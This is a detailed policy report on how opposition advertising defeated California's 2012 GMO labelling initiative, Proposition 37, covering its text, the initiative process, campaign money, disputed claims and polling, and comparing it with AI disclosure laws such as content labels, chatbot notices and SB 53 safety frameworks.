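# How advertising defeated California's 2012 GMO labelling measure, and what that implies for AI disclosure rules

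## Proposition 37, the initiative process and AI disclosure rules

Proposition 37, on California's ballot of 6 November 2012, would have required labels on food from genetically engineered plants and animals (often called genetically modified organisms, or GMOs), whose genetic material has been altered in a laboratory. It would also have stopped sellers from calling such food "natural". No American state then had a general labelling law of this kind. A poll in late September, for the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times*, found 61 percent in favour and 25 percent against. Food and agricultural companies then paid for a large advertising campaign against it, and the measure lost with 6,088,714 votes for (48.6 percent) and 6,442,371 against (51.4 percent), according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37, Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Initiative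 (2012)*.

The cause of that reversal matters because lawmakers are beginning to write similar rules for artificial intelligence. Proposition 37 was mostly a *disclosure mandate*, a law that requires a seller or developer to publish information without restricting what it may sell or build. Shops could have kept selling chips made from engineered corn as long as the bags were properly labelled. The measure may have lost because opponents with enough money can defeat any disclosure rule, in which case AI rules face the same danger. But the cause may instead have been its particular text or the use of a ballot to pass it, which would make the lesson narrower.

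### What the measure required

From 1 July 2014, Proposition 37 would have treated any food on retail sale in California as misbranded if it was, or might have been, made even partly with genetic engineering and the seller did not disclose this. A raw product such as a papaya would have needed the words "Genetically Engineered" on the front of the package, or on the shelf or bin if it had no package. Processed food would have needed "Partially Produced with Genetic Engineering" or "May be Partially Produced with Genetic Engineering" on the front or back of the package. The maker would not have had to identify the engineered ingredient.

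The labelling duty would have applied to a large share of supermarket food. *Proposition 37* (2012), the analysis sent to every voter by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, cited estimates that 40 to 70 percent of food products in Californian grocery stores contained some engineered ingredients. In 2011 American farmers grew 88 percent of their corn and 94 percent of their soybeans from engineered seed.

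The ban on the word "natural" would have applied to labels, shop signs and advertising, and it was loosely drafted. It covered food that met the measure's definition of either "genetically engineered" or "processed food", and the second definition included anything canned, frozen, cooked, pressed or milled. The Legislative Analyst's Office therefore warned voters that courts might apply the ban to some processed foods whether or not genetic engineering was involved. Supporters of the measure challenged that warning in court and got "all" processed foods changed to "some". *California's Proposition 37* (Hogan, Kaplowitz and Baptiste, 2012), a legal analysis from the University of California, Davis, describes the clause as an ambiguity for regulators or judges to settle. The ban would also have taken effect straight after the election, about 20 months before the labelling requirement.

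Proposition 37 had nine exemptions from its labelling requirement. Several covered whole classes of food, namely alcoholic drinks, certified organic food, medical food, and meals from restaurants or other food for immediate consumption. Meat and milk were also exempt unless the animal itself was engineered, so a steak from a cow that ate engineered corn would have needed no label, but engineered salmon would have. Other exemptions covered small amounts of engineered material. Processed food was exempt if its only engineered content was an enzyme or a processing aid (a substance that largely disappears during manufacture). Until July 2019, the measure would also have exempted food with up to ten engineered ingredients, each no more than half a percent of its weight.

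Under the remaining exemptions, a product could go without a label if its supplier swore that nobody had knowingly grown it from engineered seed or mixed engineered food into it, or if an independent organisation certified it by an approved method of sampling and testing. Grocers would have done most of this work, because they would generally have had to be able to document why each unlabelled product was exempt.

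Opponents described the exemptions as favours to special interests, a charge with mixed support. Hogan and colleagues found that European Union rules also exempted meat and milk from animals given engineered feed, which weakens the charge. But they thought the organic exemption unnecessary, because organic rules already exclude engineered seed, and they called the campaign's legal reason for leaving out alcohol "strained". In *California's Proposition 37*, the agricultural economists Carter, Gruère and colleagues (2012) objected that the text set different standards for accidental traces in organic and conventional food, which favoured organic producers. Those producers were among the measure's main funders.

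Both the state and private individuals could enforce the measure. The Attorney General or a district attorney could seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $1,000 for each day of a violation. The measure also included a *private right of action*, which lets individuals sue to enforce a law. Any person could ask a court to stop a violation without showing an injury of their own, and the court could award them lawyers' fees and the costs of investigating the case. A consumer could also sue for damages of at least the retail price of every package in violation, without proving any specific loss or reliance on the missing label.

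Proposition 65, a 1986 California initiative on warnings about toxic chemicals, also let private citizens sue, and voters had passed it by about two to one. After complaints of frivolous suits, the legislature began in 2001 to require a "certificate of merit" from plaintiffs and let the Attorney General investigate their claims. Hogan and colleagues noted that Proposition 37 had no such safeguards, but they considered the fear of heavy litigation costs largely unfounded. They relied on the Legislative Analyst's Office, which expected little long-run effect on court budgets and estimated that regulating the labels would cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and slightly over $1 million a year. Those estimates cover government costs, not what a small grocer would have paid to settle a claim, which was the concern in many newspaper editorials against the measure.

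### How an initiative becomes law

Proposition 37 was an *initiative statute*, an ordinary law that citizens propose by petition and voters enact without the legislature. California adopted the procedure in 1911. The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017) describes its current stages. Sponsors first write the law and send it to the Attorney General with a $2,000 fee. The public then has 30 days to comment. Sponsors can change the text until five days after the comment period ends, when the wording becomes final.

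The Attorney General next writes the official title and summary, including an estimate of the effect on state and local budgets, and this text must appear on every page that people sign. Small differences in wording can matter. *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012) preserves the official summary of Proposition 37, which stated that the measure would prohibit marketing "such food, or other processed food" as natural. The measure's supporters disputed this broad reading of the loose clause.

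Sponsors then have 180 days to collect signatures from registered voters equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. For the 2026 ballot, that was 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). The legislature must hold hearings once sponsors have a quarter of the signatures, but it can neither amend the measure nor keep it off the ballot. County officials check a random sample of the signatures. According to Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California*, the measure passes if the projected total is above 110 percent of the requirement, fails if it is below 95 percent, and otherwise goes to a check of every signature. Successful measures qualify 131 days before a general election.

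The rules were slightly different in 2012, when supporters had 150 days to collect 504,760 signatures. James Wheaton filed the final version of Proposition 37 in December 2011 and received its title in February. Supporters handed in about 970,000 signatures in early May, at a cost of about $1.46 million, and the measure qualified on 11 June.

An initiative passes if it wins a simple majority of the votes cast on it. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that sponsors had submitted 2,152 initiatives since 1911. Of these, 19 percent gathered enough signatures, and voters passed 35 percent of the 401 that reached the ballot. Klaus and colleagues add that voters in doubt tend to choose No, which leaves the law as it is. Such a *status quo vote* does not necessarily express a view of the policy.

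A successful initiative is hard to change. Under Article II of the state constitution, the legislature can amend or repeal an initiative statute only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative itself permits otherwise (Justia, *California Constitution*). The rule is broad because any statute that operates within an initiative's scope counts as an amendment to it (SCOCAblog, *The Blattner doctrine*). Of the 21 states with initiative statutes, only California and Arizona require a public vote on substantive changes, and eleven set no limits on changes by the legislature (Ballotpedia, *Legislative alterations of ballot initiatives*).

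Proposition 37 allowed the legislature to amend it, but only by a two-thirds vote of each house and only to further its purpose. A bill to clarify the "natural" clause would probably have met that test. Curbs on frivolous suits might have met it too, as the legislature added such curbs to Proposition 65 under a similar amendment clause. Abolishing the private right of action would have been much harder to defend.

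A bill's text stays open to bargaining. Its author can rewrite it in committee, drop a clause to win a vote or quiet an opponent, and come back the next year. A committee can also stop it with little publicity. AB 88, a California bill to label engineered salmon, cleared one Assembly committee in April 2011 and failed in another the following January. If a bill passes, the governor can veto it, as Gavin Newsom did in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, before signing the more modest SB 53 a year later. The legislature can also amend a law at any time. California enacted a law on AI-generated content in 2024, amended it in 2025 and rewrote much of it on 30 September 2026, weeks after it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). If voters had enacted the same text as an initiative without an amendment clause,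 each revision would have needed a statewide vote.

The initiative and legislative routes have moved closer together since Proposition 37. A 2014 change allows sponsors to withdraw an initiative after gathering the signatures, so they can offer to drop it in exchange for a bill. Ballotpedia News reported that sponsors withdrew six in 2024, some after a compromise with the governor and legislature. The sponsors of Proposition 37 did not have this option once opposition money began to arrive. The legislature's laws can also go before voters, because opponents of most new statutes have 90 days to gather signatures for a referendum.

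### Four kinds of AI disclosure rule

Disclosure mandates for AI differ mainly in where the information appears and who is likely to read it. The most familiar kind is a *label on AI-generated content*, a mark on an image, video or sound recording that AI has made or altered. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect in early August 2026 alongside similar European rules. It relies heavily on data embedded in the file that record when and how the content was created and how AI tools have changed it (Hernandez, 2026, *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California*). Reading such data takes a detection tool, and some of those tools were missing when the law took effect (Gonzalez, 2026, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*). Other content labels are plainly visible. A law that Newsom signed in September 2026 requires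 advertisements with AI-generated actors to disclose these "synthetic performers" (Law360, *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*).

A chatbot notice applies to a conversation and tells customers that they are talking to a machine. Large businesses in California that run chatbots will have to give this notice from 2027, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026).

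*Published summaries of training data* describe the material a model learned from. A 2024 California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post such a summary on their websites. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources of the data and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, defined as those whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The largest of these companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the government receives this information before the public does.

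Among AI disclosure rules, content labels are the closest to the food labels that Proposition 37 would have required. Both stay with the item, can reach an ordinary person at the moment of use, and describe how the item was made rather than whether it is harmful. Both also need rules for borderline cases. Proposition 37 had to address enzymes, trace amounts and animal feed, and a content label needs a rule for photographs that an editor has merely sharpened with an AI tool. Both therefore involve thresholds, exemptions and duties along the supply chain. The Californian act first covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, and had an exemption for media and entertainment. The legislature has since extended it to large online platforms and camera makers, abolished the user threshold and narrowed the exemption. The visible notice on synthetic performers is closer to a food label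 than embedded data is, because a viewer may never see the data.

The chatbot notice is as direct as a food label but simpler, since a business generally knows whether a machine is answering. A training-data summary is like a list of ingredients on a web page that few customers will open, and Proposition 37 did not require a list of ingredients.

Safety frameworks are the AI disclosures least like a food label. They describe a company's conduct, and their likely readers are regulators, researchers and journalists. Only a handful of companies have to write one, retailers don't have to keep records, and under SB 53 only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. A framework also doesn't help anyone choose between two products on a shelf, which was the stated purpose of Proposition 37.

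## The 2012 campaign: money, messages and result

### Who paid

Opponents of Proposition 37 raised more than half of their money before the end of August 2012. By the middle of that month they had raised $11.9 million, $9.98 million of it since 30 June, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Opponents of campaign to require GMO labels raise $12 million*. In one week soon afterwards they reported 22 contributions worth another $13 million, according to the newspaper's *Food growers, beverage firms bolster effort against Prop. 37*. Supporters had raised about $3 million by then.

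The donors gave money when the measure looked likely to pass, weeks before the September poll that found 61 percent in favour, so they were not reacting to a tightening race. This is *endogenous spending*, meaning that the amount spent depends on how the campaign already seems to be going. It makes the effect of money hard to judge from election results, because companies have most reason to spend against measures that would otherwise win.

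Six companies that sell seed and pesticides, Monsanto, DuPont, Dow, Bayer, BASF and Syngenta, gave about half of the opposition money. They had given $13.5 million by late August, according to the Yes campaign's press release *Monsanto Gives $4.2 Million to Kill California GMO Labeling Initiative* (PR Newswire), and about $21.5 million by the election. Most of the rest came from makers of packaged food and drink. Of the twenty largest contributors in August, only Nestlé USA was based in California, according to the same release.

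The supporters' money came mainly from organic and natural-food businesses and from groups that campaign for them. The table lists the largest donors on each side, according to Ballotpedia's *Donations to California's 2012 ballot propositions*.

| Against | Amount | For | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto | $8.11 million | Organic Consumers Fund | $1.73 million |
| DuPont | $5.40 million | Mercola Health Resources | $1.13 million |
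| PepsiCo | $2.43 million | Kent Whealy | $1.00 million |
| BASF, Bayer, Dow, Syngenta | $2.00 million each | Dr. Bronner's Magic Soaps | $0.57 million |
| Kraft | $1.95 million | Stillonger Trust | $0.44 million |
| Coca-Cola | $1.65 million | Lundberg Family Farms | $0.25 million |

Ballotpedia also credits Nature's Path, an organic food company, with $1,132,200, the same figure it gives for Mercola. This is probably a copying error. *47 Donors of $1 Million or More Make Up 80%* (2012), a list that the campaign-finance research group MapLight compiled from state data two days before the election, includes Mercola but not Nature's Path.

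Monsanto alone gave nearly as much as all the supporters combined. But both sides stood to gain commercially from the result, and the No campaign stressed the organic industry's financial stake.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals range from about $44 million to $46 million against the measure, and from just under $9 million to $10.6 million for it. They differ because people have added up the same filings with the California Secretary of State in different ways.

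Some committees worked on several measures at once, which makes the money for and against Proposition 37 harder to total. The California Grocers Association had a single committee for Yes on Proposition 30, a tax increase, and No on Proposition 37. Another committee, run by the Ballot Initiative Strategy Center, took positions on eight measures, including Yes on 37. MapLight warned journalists in National Law Review's *CA Ballot Measure Funding Updated Nov 2 Over 368M Raised* (2012) that it counted such committees' money under every measure they worked on. The higher figure for the supporters, $10.6 million, has this problem. It is the difference between the $54.6 million total and the $44 million against in Center for Health Journalism's *What's in a name?*, which lists the eight-measure committee among the supporters. Adding up several committees can also count money twice when one passes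 it to another.

Company totals need the same care. MapLight's figures of about $3.8 million each for PepsiCo and Coca-Cola include what they gave for Proposition 30. Ballotpedia separates the two measures, but its combined total of $48.9 million for Proposition 37 cannot be complete, because its lists of large donors add up to about $50 million. It also lists $502,000 from the Grocery Manufacturers Association, while MapLight lists $2,002,000. The larger figure is more plausible because the No campaign's flyer named the association as one of its three main funders.

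For Proposition 37 alone, the filings indicate roughly $45 million against the measure and $9 million for it, or about five to one. The wider count of the supporters' committees brings the ratio closer to four to one.

The No side's television advertising appears to have begun around the start of October. San Diego Free Press' *Debunked 6 Lies That Biotech and Big Food Are Telling Voters* (2012), which supported the measure, reported that month that opponents had already withdrawn and re-shot their first commercial, and blamed the advertisements for a 19-point drop in the polls. By 14 October the opponents had raised $35.6 million and the supporters $7.7 million, according to Hogan and colleagues. In the last days of the campaign, Lake County News' *Battle over Proposition 37 continues into final days of fall campaign* (2012) said its readers had probably seen more advertising about this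 measure than about most initiatives in recent memory.

### The arguments against

The No campaign attacked the way the measure would inform shoppers, and rarely argued that they should not know what was in their food. No on 37's flyer *Information About Proposition 37* called the measure a "deceptive food labeling scheme" that would ban tens of thousands of safe products unless their makers relabelled or reformulated them. This made a disclosure rule sound like a ban, which was accurate only in the sense that selling an unlabelled product would have been illegal.

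The exemptions gave the opponents' campaign its simplest examples. The measure would have required labels on soy milk but not cow's milk, on fruit juice but not beer or wine, and on food from a grocery but not the same food from a restaurant. These examples were accurate. The campaign's claim that the exemptions were absurd and politically motivated was weaker, because other countries had made similar ones. Japan and South Korea, for example, both exempted alcohol, as Hogan and colleagues noted. The campaign also claimed that foreign food would be exempt if sellers "simply claim" it was free of engineered ingredients, but the measure required a sworn statement and applied the same rule to American suppliers. In the state's voter guide, the opponents also said, without citing a source, that the measure exempted two-thirds of the food Californians eat.

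The measure's text largely supported the campaign's warnings about lawsuits. It would have let consumers sue without showing any specific harm, and the flyer warned of "shakedown lawsuits" against farmers and grocers. But in the voter guide, the opponents wrote that lawyers could sue without proof of a violation. The measure did not allow that, because a plaintiff would still have had to prove that the label was missing or wrong.

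The supporters handled this argument badly. In a press release of 13 October, their spokeswoman, Stacy Malkan, wrote that any penalties would go only to the state. Karl Haro von Mogel, a critic of the measure, checked its text and found that consumers who sued could collect damages themselves. Haro von Mogel (2012) reports in *Why Did Proposition 37 Fail?* that the campaign ignored his questions for a week and then quietly changed the release.

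The claim about cost to taxpayers had the least support. The flyer called the measure "a blank check", and the opponents' rebuttal in the voter guide attributed a cost of "millions" to the official analysis. That analysis estimated that regulation would cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to over $1 million a year. Two years at the upper end would reach "millions", but $1 million a year is only about four cents for each of the 23.8 million Californians eligible to register. The *Merced Sun-Star*, which opposed the measure, accepted that the cost would be small but objected that the text provided no money to cover it.

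### The cost of groceries

The No side told voters that the measure would add up to $400 a year to a household's grocery bill, and called this a "hidden food tax". Supporters publicised a report by Joanna Shepherd-Bailey, a law professor at Emory University, that put the increase in annual food costs at $1.37.

The two reports mostly estimated the costs of different responses to the measure, as *Estimated Household Food Costs Vary By Study* (IVN, 2012) explained. Shepherd-Bailey assumed that all or most manufacturers would keep their recipes and print new labels. The opponents' analysts assumed that manufacturers would avoid the label by switching to organic or other non-engineered ingredients, which cost more. The two sides hardly disagreed about the cost of the labels themselves. The opponents' analysts considered simple relabelling only briefly and estimated that it would cost food distributors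 between $3 million and $8 million, or less than a dollar for each of California's roughly 12.5 million households.

The dispute therefore depended on whether manufacturers would change their ingredients to avoid the label, as opponents assumed. Companies in Europe did so after the European Union made labels compulsory, and Carter, Gruère and colleagues reported that no products on European shelves ended up carrying one. These economists were strongly critical of Proposition 37, but they did not expect the same in California. American farmers grew mostly engineered corn and soybeans, and changing ingredients for a single state might not be profitable. The economists thought that most affected products would carry the label, perhaps so many that shoppers would learn to ignore it. That prediction undermines the $400 figure, but they still expected average prices to rise as organic food took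 sales from cheaper non-engineered products.

The two sides also disagreed about accidental traces of engineered material. Carter and colleagues wrote that the measure would allow no such traces after 2019, which would force suppliers of non-engineered food to keep their grain strictly apart or accept the label. Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network, which supported the measure, called this plainly false in *Prop 37*. The measure's text supports the network's view, since the exemption for food with sworn statements covered accidental mixing. But someone would have had to collect and keep those statements, and that cost makes it hard to accept the supporters' claim in the voter guide that putting information on a label "doesn't cost anything". Haro von Mogel thought the $400 figure was an exaggerated worst case, but found the claim of no cost even less believable.

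According to SourceWatch's *California's Proposition 37 of 2012*, the No coalition funded a study by Julian Alston and Daniel Sumner, economists at the University of California, Davis, that predicted higher food prices. The funding does not make the study wrong, but voters had few estimates that were independent of both campaigns.

A simple model shows why the cost figure could matter so much. Zilberman, Kaplan and colleagues (2013), in *Lessons from the California GM Labeling Proposition*, assumed that each person has a *willingness to pay* for labels, the largest yearly price rise at which they would still support them, and votes Yes if this is more than the rise they expect. If W is the median willingness to pay and everyone expects the same price rise P, the measure passes when W is greater than P. An opposing campaign can therefore defeat a measure that would have passed by persuading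 people that labels are worth less to them, which lowers W, or that labels will cost more, which raises P.

With W at $100, a figure Zilberman and colleagues used as an illustration, the measure passes if voters believe the $1.37 estimate and fails if they believe the $400 estimate, without anyone changing their mind about genetic engineering. The model omits factors such as distrust of the sponsors and the habit of voting No when in doubt, and its designers did not measure what voters expected to pay. It shows how the argument about prices could have decided the vote on its own, but not whether it did.

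### The right to know, and the newspapers

The Yes campaign's main message was that people have a right to know what is in their food, and in the voter guide it asked voters to consider only that question. It pointed out that more than 40 countries required GMO labels, and that some of the companies opposing the measure had also fought to keep calorie, fat and salt information off food packages. The California Democratic Party, the Green Party and the restaurant chain Chipotle endorsed the measure.

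The supporters' second argument was easier to attack. They told voters that some doctors and scientists linked engineered food to allergies and other health risks, and urged them not to "gamble" on their families' health. In September a new study claimed that engineered food caused tumours in rats. According to Haro von Mogel, the campaign promoted the study at once and dropped it about a week later, after scientists had found serious flaws, but its scripts for telephone volunteers still mentioned tumours just before the election. Michael Hiltzik, a *Los Angeles Times* columnist, accused the campaign of using "weapons-grade junk science".

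The supporters' health argument let the No side cite scientific bodies in response. The American Medical Association had stated in June 2012 that there was no scientific justification for special labels on genetically modified foods, and the opponents printed this in the flyer and the voter guide. The statement would have mattered less if supporters had argued only for the right to know, because people can want to know how food was made without thinking it dangerous.

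Ballotpedia lists 17 newspaper editorials opposing the measure and four supporting it. At least ten of the 17 objected to lawsuits or legal trouble. Others complained about the paperwork for small grocers, the clause on "natural" food, or the interest of the measure's largest donor. Several said they liked the idea of labelling. The *Contra Costa Times* wrote that it would have supported a law that only required labelling, and the *Modesto Bee* feared that such a flawed measure would "set back the cause of labeling".

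Supporters saw the industry's influence in the editorials. After the vote, the public health lawyer Michele Simon complained that editors had often used "the very same industry talking points" (*Lies, Dirty Tricks and $45 Million Kill GMO Labeling in California*, Food Safety News). The industry may have influenced them, since campaigns lobby editorial boards directly. But ten of the 17 editorials appeared in September, before most of the advertising, and the measure's enforcement and "natural" clauses did contain the faults they described.

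### Disputed mailers and credentials

Simon's article lists the supporters' complaints about the No side's conduct, and Haro von Mogel answered a few of them. The two writers agreed on more of the facts about those few complaints than their titles suggest.

The first dispute was over Henry Miller, a former official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The No side's television commercial implied that he was a professor at Stanford University, but he worked at the Hoover Institution, a research centre on the Stanford campus. The university complained and the campaign edited the commercial, but Simon wrote that many people had already seen it and that the campaign repeated the claim in a mailer. Haro von Mogel accepted that this was an error, but pointed out that the Yes campaign had also had to re-edit a video, which wrongly implied that the historian James McWilliams had called the pesticide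 DDT safe.

Another mailer printed the FDA's logo beside a sentence in which the agency appeared to condemn "a labeling policy like Prop 37" as "inherently misleading". Simon had heard that some voters took this to mean that the FDA opposed the measure. The agency had taken no position on Prop 37, but it had described compulsory labels for engineered food in general as "inherently misleading", so Haro von Mogel considered the quotation genuine and its presentation misleading.

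In the voter guide, the opponents listed the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics among the organisations that had found engineered foods safe. The academy had no position on the question and complained. The supporters exaggerated too. San Diego Free Press wrongly told readers that the guide had listed the academy as an opponent of Proposition 37. Simon also accused the No campaign of claiming an endorsement from the *San Francisco Examiner*, which had recommended a Yes vote, and of advertising in mailers designed to look as if they came from the Democratic Party, the police or environmental groups.

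The most serious charge against the Yes campaign concerned its announcement, four days before the election, that the Department of Justice and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had opened a criminal investigation into the No campaign. The department denied this. The state's campaign regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, also fined the Yes committee $1,500 because the names of its main funders were hard to read in at least two online videos. The commission's *Stipulation, Decision and Order* records that the committee corrected the videos before the vote.

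Neither side was blameless, but the No side could reach far more people with its account. A viewer who saw only the first version of the Miller commercial was unlikely to hear the correction.

### The result, and two explanations of it

The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2012), signed on 14 December, certified the result as 48.6 percent for the measure and 51.4 percent against.

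The 53 to 47 defeat that much of the press still reports for Proposition 37 was the count on the morning after the election, when more than a quarter of the eventual votes were missing. Meat+Poultry's *Measure to require GMO labeling fails in California* reported 4,809,628 votes against and 4,260,123 for at that point. The later ballots favoured the measure by about 53 to 47, which cut the gap from roughly 550,000 votes to 353,657. If 176,829 No voters, or 1.4 percent of everyone who voted on the measure, had voted Yes, it would have become law.

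Simon blamed the defeat on money and deception. She argued that opponents had outspent supporters five to one, and that voters believed the opponents' claims about prices and lawsuits because they had no way to hear the answers. She doubted that more money or a better strategy would have saved the measure. The Center for Food Safety (2012), which had campaigned for the measure, also blamed spending by the chemical industry.

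Haro von Mogel blamed the defeat on the measure and its sponsors, who he thought had written a careless text, frightened people about food that most experts considered safe, and denied that labels would cost anything. He also thought voters had noticed who stood to gain. Ronnie Cummins, whose Organic Consumers Association was among the main funders, had written openly that changing the labelling laws was the first step in taking organic food from a 4.2 percent market share to dominance. Kent Bradford, who directed a seed research centre at the University of California, Davis, told Haro von Mogel that a simple initiative with simple enforcement and no special exemptions might have passed.

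Both writers had a stake in the argument. Haro von Mogel noted that Simon had been a paid writer and spokesperson for the Yes campaign. He himself openly defended genetic engineering, though he declared no funding from either campaign or from the industry.

The two explanations are compatible, and Bradford combines them, arguing that the flaws gave the No campaign something to advertise. The timing suggests that the flaws alone were not enough to defeat the measure. Six of the hostile editorials had appeared by 23 September, when pollsters finished the survey that found 61 percent still in favour. Most voters therefore probably heard the criticism through advertising. The timing doesn't show whether the advertisements worked because they were misleading, because they were accurate about the lawsuits and exemptions, or because there were so many of them.

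The narrow margin makes it harder to identify what defeated the measure. Because 1.4 percent of voters could have reversed the result, almost anything that moved a few of them might have been enough, including the $400 estimate, the right to sue and the false report of a criminal investigation. One election can't show which of them did. That would take a vote on the same text without the advertising, or a vote with the same advertising on a text with fewer exemptions and no private lawsuits, and California held neither.

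## Polls: what early support for a disclosure rule measures

In September 2012, pollsters found 61 percent support for Proposition 37. They had interviewed voters before the opponents' television campaign began, as Lifsher noted in the *Los Angeles Times*, so their figure shows the measure's *early lead*, the margin it held before paid advertising started. Most of that lead was gone by mid-October. The last column of the table leaves out undecided voters because their numbers varied widely between polls.

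| Dates (2012) | Pollster and sample | Yes | No | Undecided | Yes, among decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 July | Business Roundtable, online, 800 likely voters | 64.9 | 23.9 | 11.3 | 73 |
| 17–23 September | USC/*Los Angeles Times*, 1,504 registered voters | 61 | 25 | 14 | 71 |
| Late September | Business Roundtable, online, likely voters | 66.9 | 22.3 | 10.8 | 75 |
| 7–9 October | SurveyUSA, 700 people | 39 | 30 | 31 | 57 |
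| 7–10 October | Business Roundtable, online, 830 likely voters | 48.3 | 40.2 | 11.5 | 55 |
| 15–21 October | USC/*Los Angeles Times*, telephone, 1,504 registered voters | 44 | 42 | 14 | 51 |
| 21–28 October | Business Roundtable, online, 2,115 likely voters | 39.1 | 50.5 | 10.5 | 44 |
| 6 November | Result | 48.6 | 51.4 | | 49 |

Four of these polls come from one series by the California Business Roundtable, a business association, and Pepperdine University. In July, participants read the official title and summary before answering. By October, they also read the official arguments for and against, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Support for Proposition 37 is slipping, poll finds*.

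Support fell most steeply in the two weeks to 10 October, from 66.9 to 48.3 percent, while opposition rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent, according to a Reuters report in Grainews, *Ad blitz pummels support for California GMO labeling* (2012). Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist who had surveyed 1,003 Californians in late September, was unsure he had ever seen support for an issue change so much so quickly, and wrote in *Support for Prop 37 Dips Below 50%* (2012) that he was shocked the race had become so close.

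Other pollsters still showed the measure ahead. In early October, SurveyUSA had Yes leading by nine points, almost the same as the Business Roundtable's eight, but SurveyUSA found nearly three times as many undecided voters. Two weeks later the USC poll had Yes two points ahead. The Yes share of decided voters in that poll was about three points above the final result, and in the Business Roundtable's last wave it was about five points below.

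The Business Roundtable also asked about the ten other measures on the ballot, which allows a rough comparison. *Numbers on California Ballot Propositions Released* (Harel, 2012) lists the final results. Support for all eleven fell between July and late October, perhaps partly because the later participants read the opposing arguments. Proposition 37 lost 26 points, while the other ten lost about eight on average. Proposition 36, which softened the state's "three strikes" sentencing law, started with fewer people strongly in favour than Proposition 37 (23 percent against 27) but lost only four points. It faced no opposition campaign on the scale of the one against Proposition 37.

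Advertising was probably the main reason for the drop in support, though not the only one. According to KVPR's *New Poll Shows GMO Labeling Prop Losing Support* (2012), 43 percent of voters in the early October wave said they had seen advertising about the measure. For those voters alone to account for the drop, support among them would have had to fall by more than 40 points in two weeks. Probably some voters had forgotten the advertisements they saw, and others had learned the opponents' case from newspapers or friends. Chris Condon, whose firm ran the survey, blamed the No campaign and "a barrage of negative editorials".

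### Where the No votes came from

Nearly all of No's gain in California came from former supporters. In the Business Roundtable series, Yes lost 27.8 points between late September and late October, No gained 28.2, and the undecided share hardly moved. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz* reported the same pattern in the USC polls, where Yes lost 17 points and No gained 17. A retired school employee in Fresno told the newspaper that the advertisements had made her look into the issue, and she had decided farmers didn't need more regulation.

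These are net figures, because each poll questioned different people. Some supporters may have become undecided while an equal number of undecided voters moved to No, leaving the undecided share unchanged.

Oregon voted on a similar labelling measure, Measure 92, in 2014. There SurveyUSA recorded a different pattern.

| Dates (2014) | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 June | 51 | 14 | 35 |
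| 1–5 August | 54 | 16 | 30 |
| 22–24 September | 53 | 21 | 26 |
| 16–19 October | 44 | 37 | 19 |
| 23–27 October | 44 | 43 | 13 |

Between August and late October, the No side gained 27 points, 17 from undecided voters and ten from former supporters. Supporters left mainly between late September and mid-October. In the last week, No gained six more points, all from undecided voters.

The contrast with California may be due more to polling methods than to voters. Another pollster, DHM Research, found 77 percent of Oregonians in favour and 12 percent against in June 2014, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 92, Mandatory Labeling of GMOs Initiative (2014)*. Opposition was almost the same as in SurveyUSA's June poll, but only 11 percent were undecided, compared with SurveyUSA's 35 percent. Many Oregonians evidently had a weak preference for labels, and were counted as supporters under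 DHM's question but as undecided under SurveyUSA's. By October DHM had Yes at 49 percent and No at 44, so in its polls about seven-eighths of No's gain came from former supporters.

Strong supporters left too, at least in California. In the Business Roundtable's July poll, 64.9 percent supported the measure, including 18.1 percent who were only "leaning" Yes. By late October support was 39.1 percent, below the 46.8 percent it had in July without the leaners.

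The losses were also spread across age groups. East County Magazine's *Poll Finds Ballot Measure to Require Labeling of Genetically Modified Foods* (2012) reports the September USC poll, in which voters under 30 favoured the measure by 73 to 20 and the oldest group by 52 to 30. In a December survey of people who had voted, run by Lake Research Partners for the Center for Food Safety's political arm, 55 percent of voters under 30 and 39 percent of those 65 or older said they had voted Yes. If the undecided are left out of the September figures, support fell by about 24 points in both groups. The campaign persuaded both young and old voters, not only older ones who were already sceptical.

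### How often an early lead lasts

A large early lead is a poor guide to the result. Jarvis (2013), in *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions?*, compared the results of 89 California measures between 1998 and 2010 with their support in the Field Poll, a long-running state survey in which voters heard the official ballot wording. Of the 70 measures that were ahead in their first poll, 38 passed and 32 failed. Those supported by more than half of all voters in that poll did little better, with 26 passing and 20 failing.

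Measures that trailed in the first poll did much worse, with only four of 19 passing. One of the four, Proposition 21 in 2000, trailed only because that poll used a short description that most voters never saw on their ballots. The final Field Poll, usually taken within two weeks of the election, correlated much more strongly with the vote (0.80) than the first poll did (0.32).

Margins for measures in Jarvis's sample fell by nearly 20 points on average between the first poll and the vote. Proposition 37's margin fell by about 44 points, more than twice as much, from 41 ahead in the Business Roundtable's July poll to three behind. Jarvis did not separate measures by how much opponents spent, so his averages mix contested measures with ones that nobody campaigned against.

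Campaign professionals already knew that early leads were unreliable. In 2002, when Oregon was voting on an earlier food-labelling measure, Dane Waters of the Initiative and Referendum Institute said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Environmental Measures Trigger Ballot Fights* that a measure that made policy was "borderline" unless it had about 70 percent support four weeks before the election. Support for Proposition 37 peaked below that level. When John Horvick, DHM's research director, published the 77 percent figure for Oregon in 2014, he warned that similar leads had vanished in California and in Washington, which had rejected a labelling measure in 2013 (OPB, *Most Northwest Residents Say They Want Labeling*).

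### Why early leads shrink

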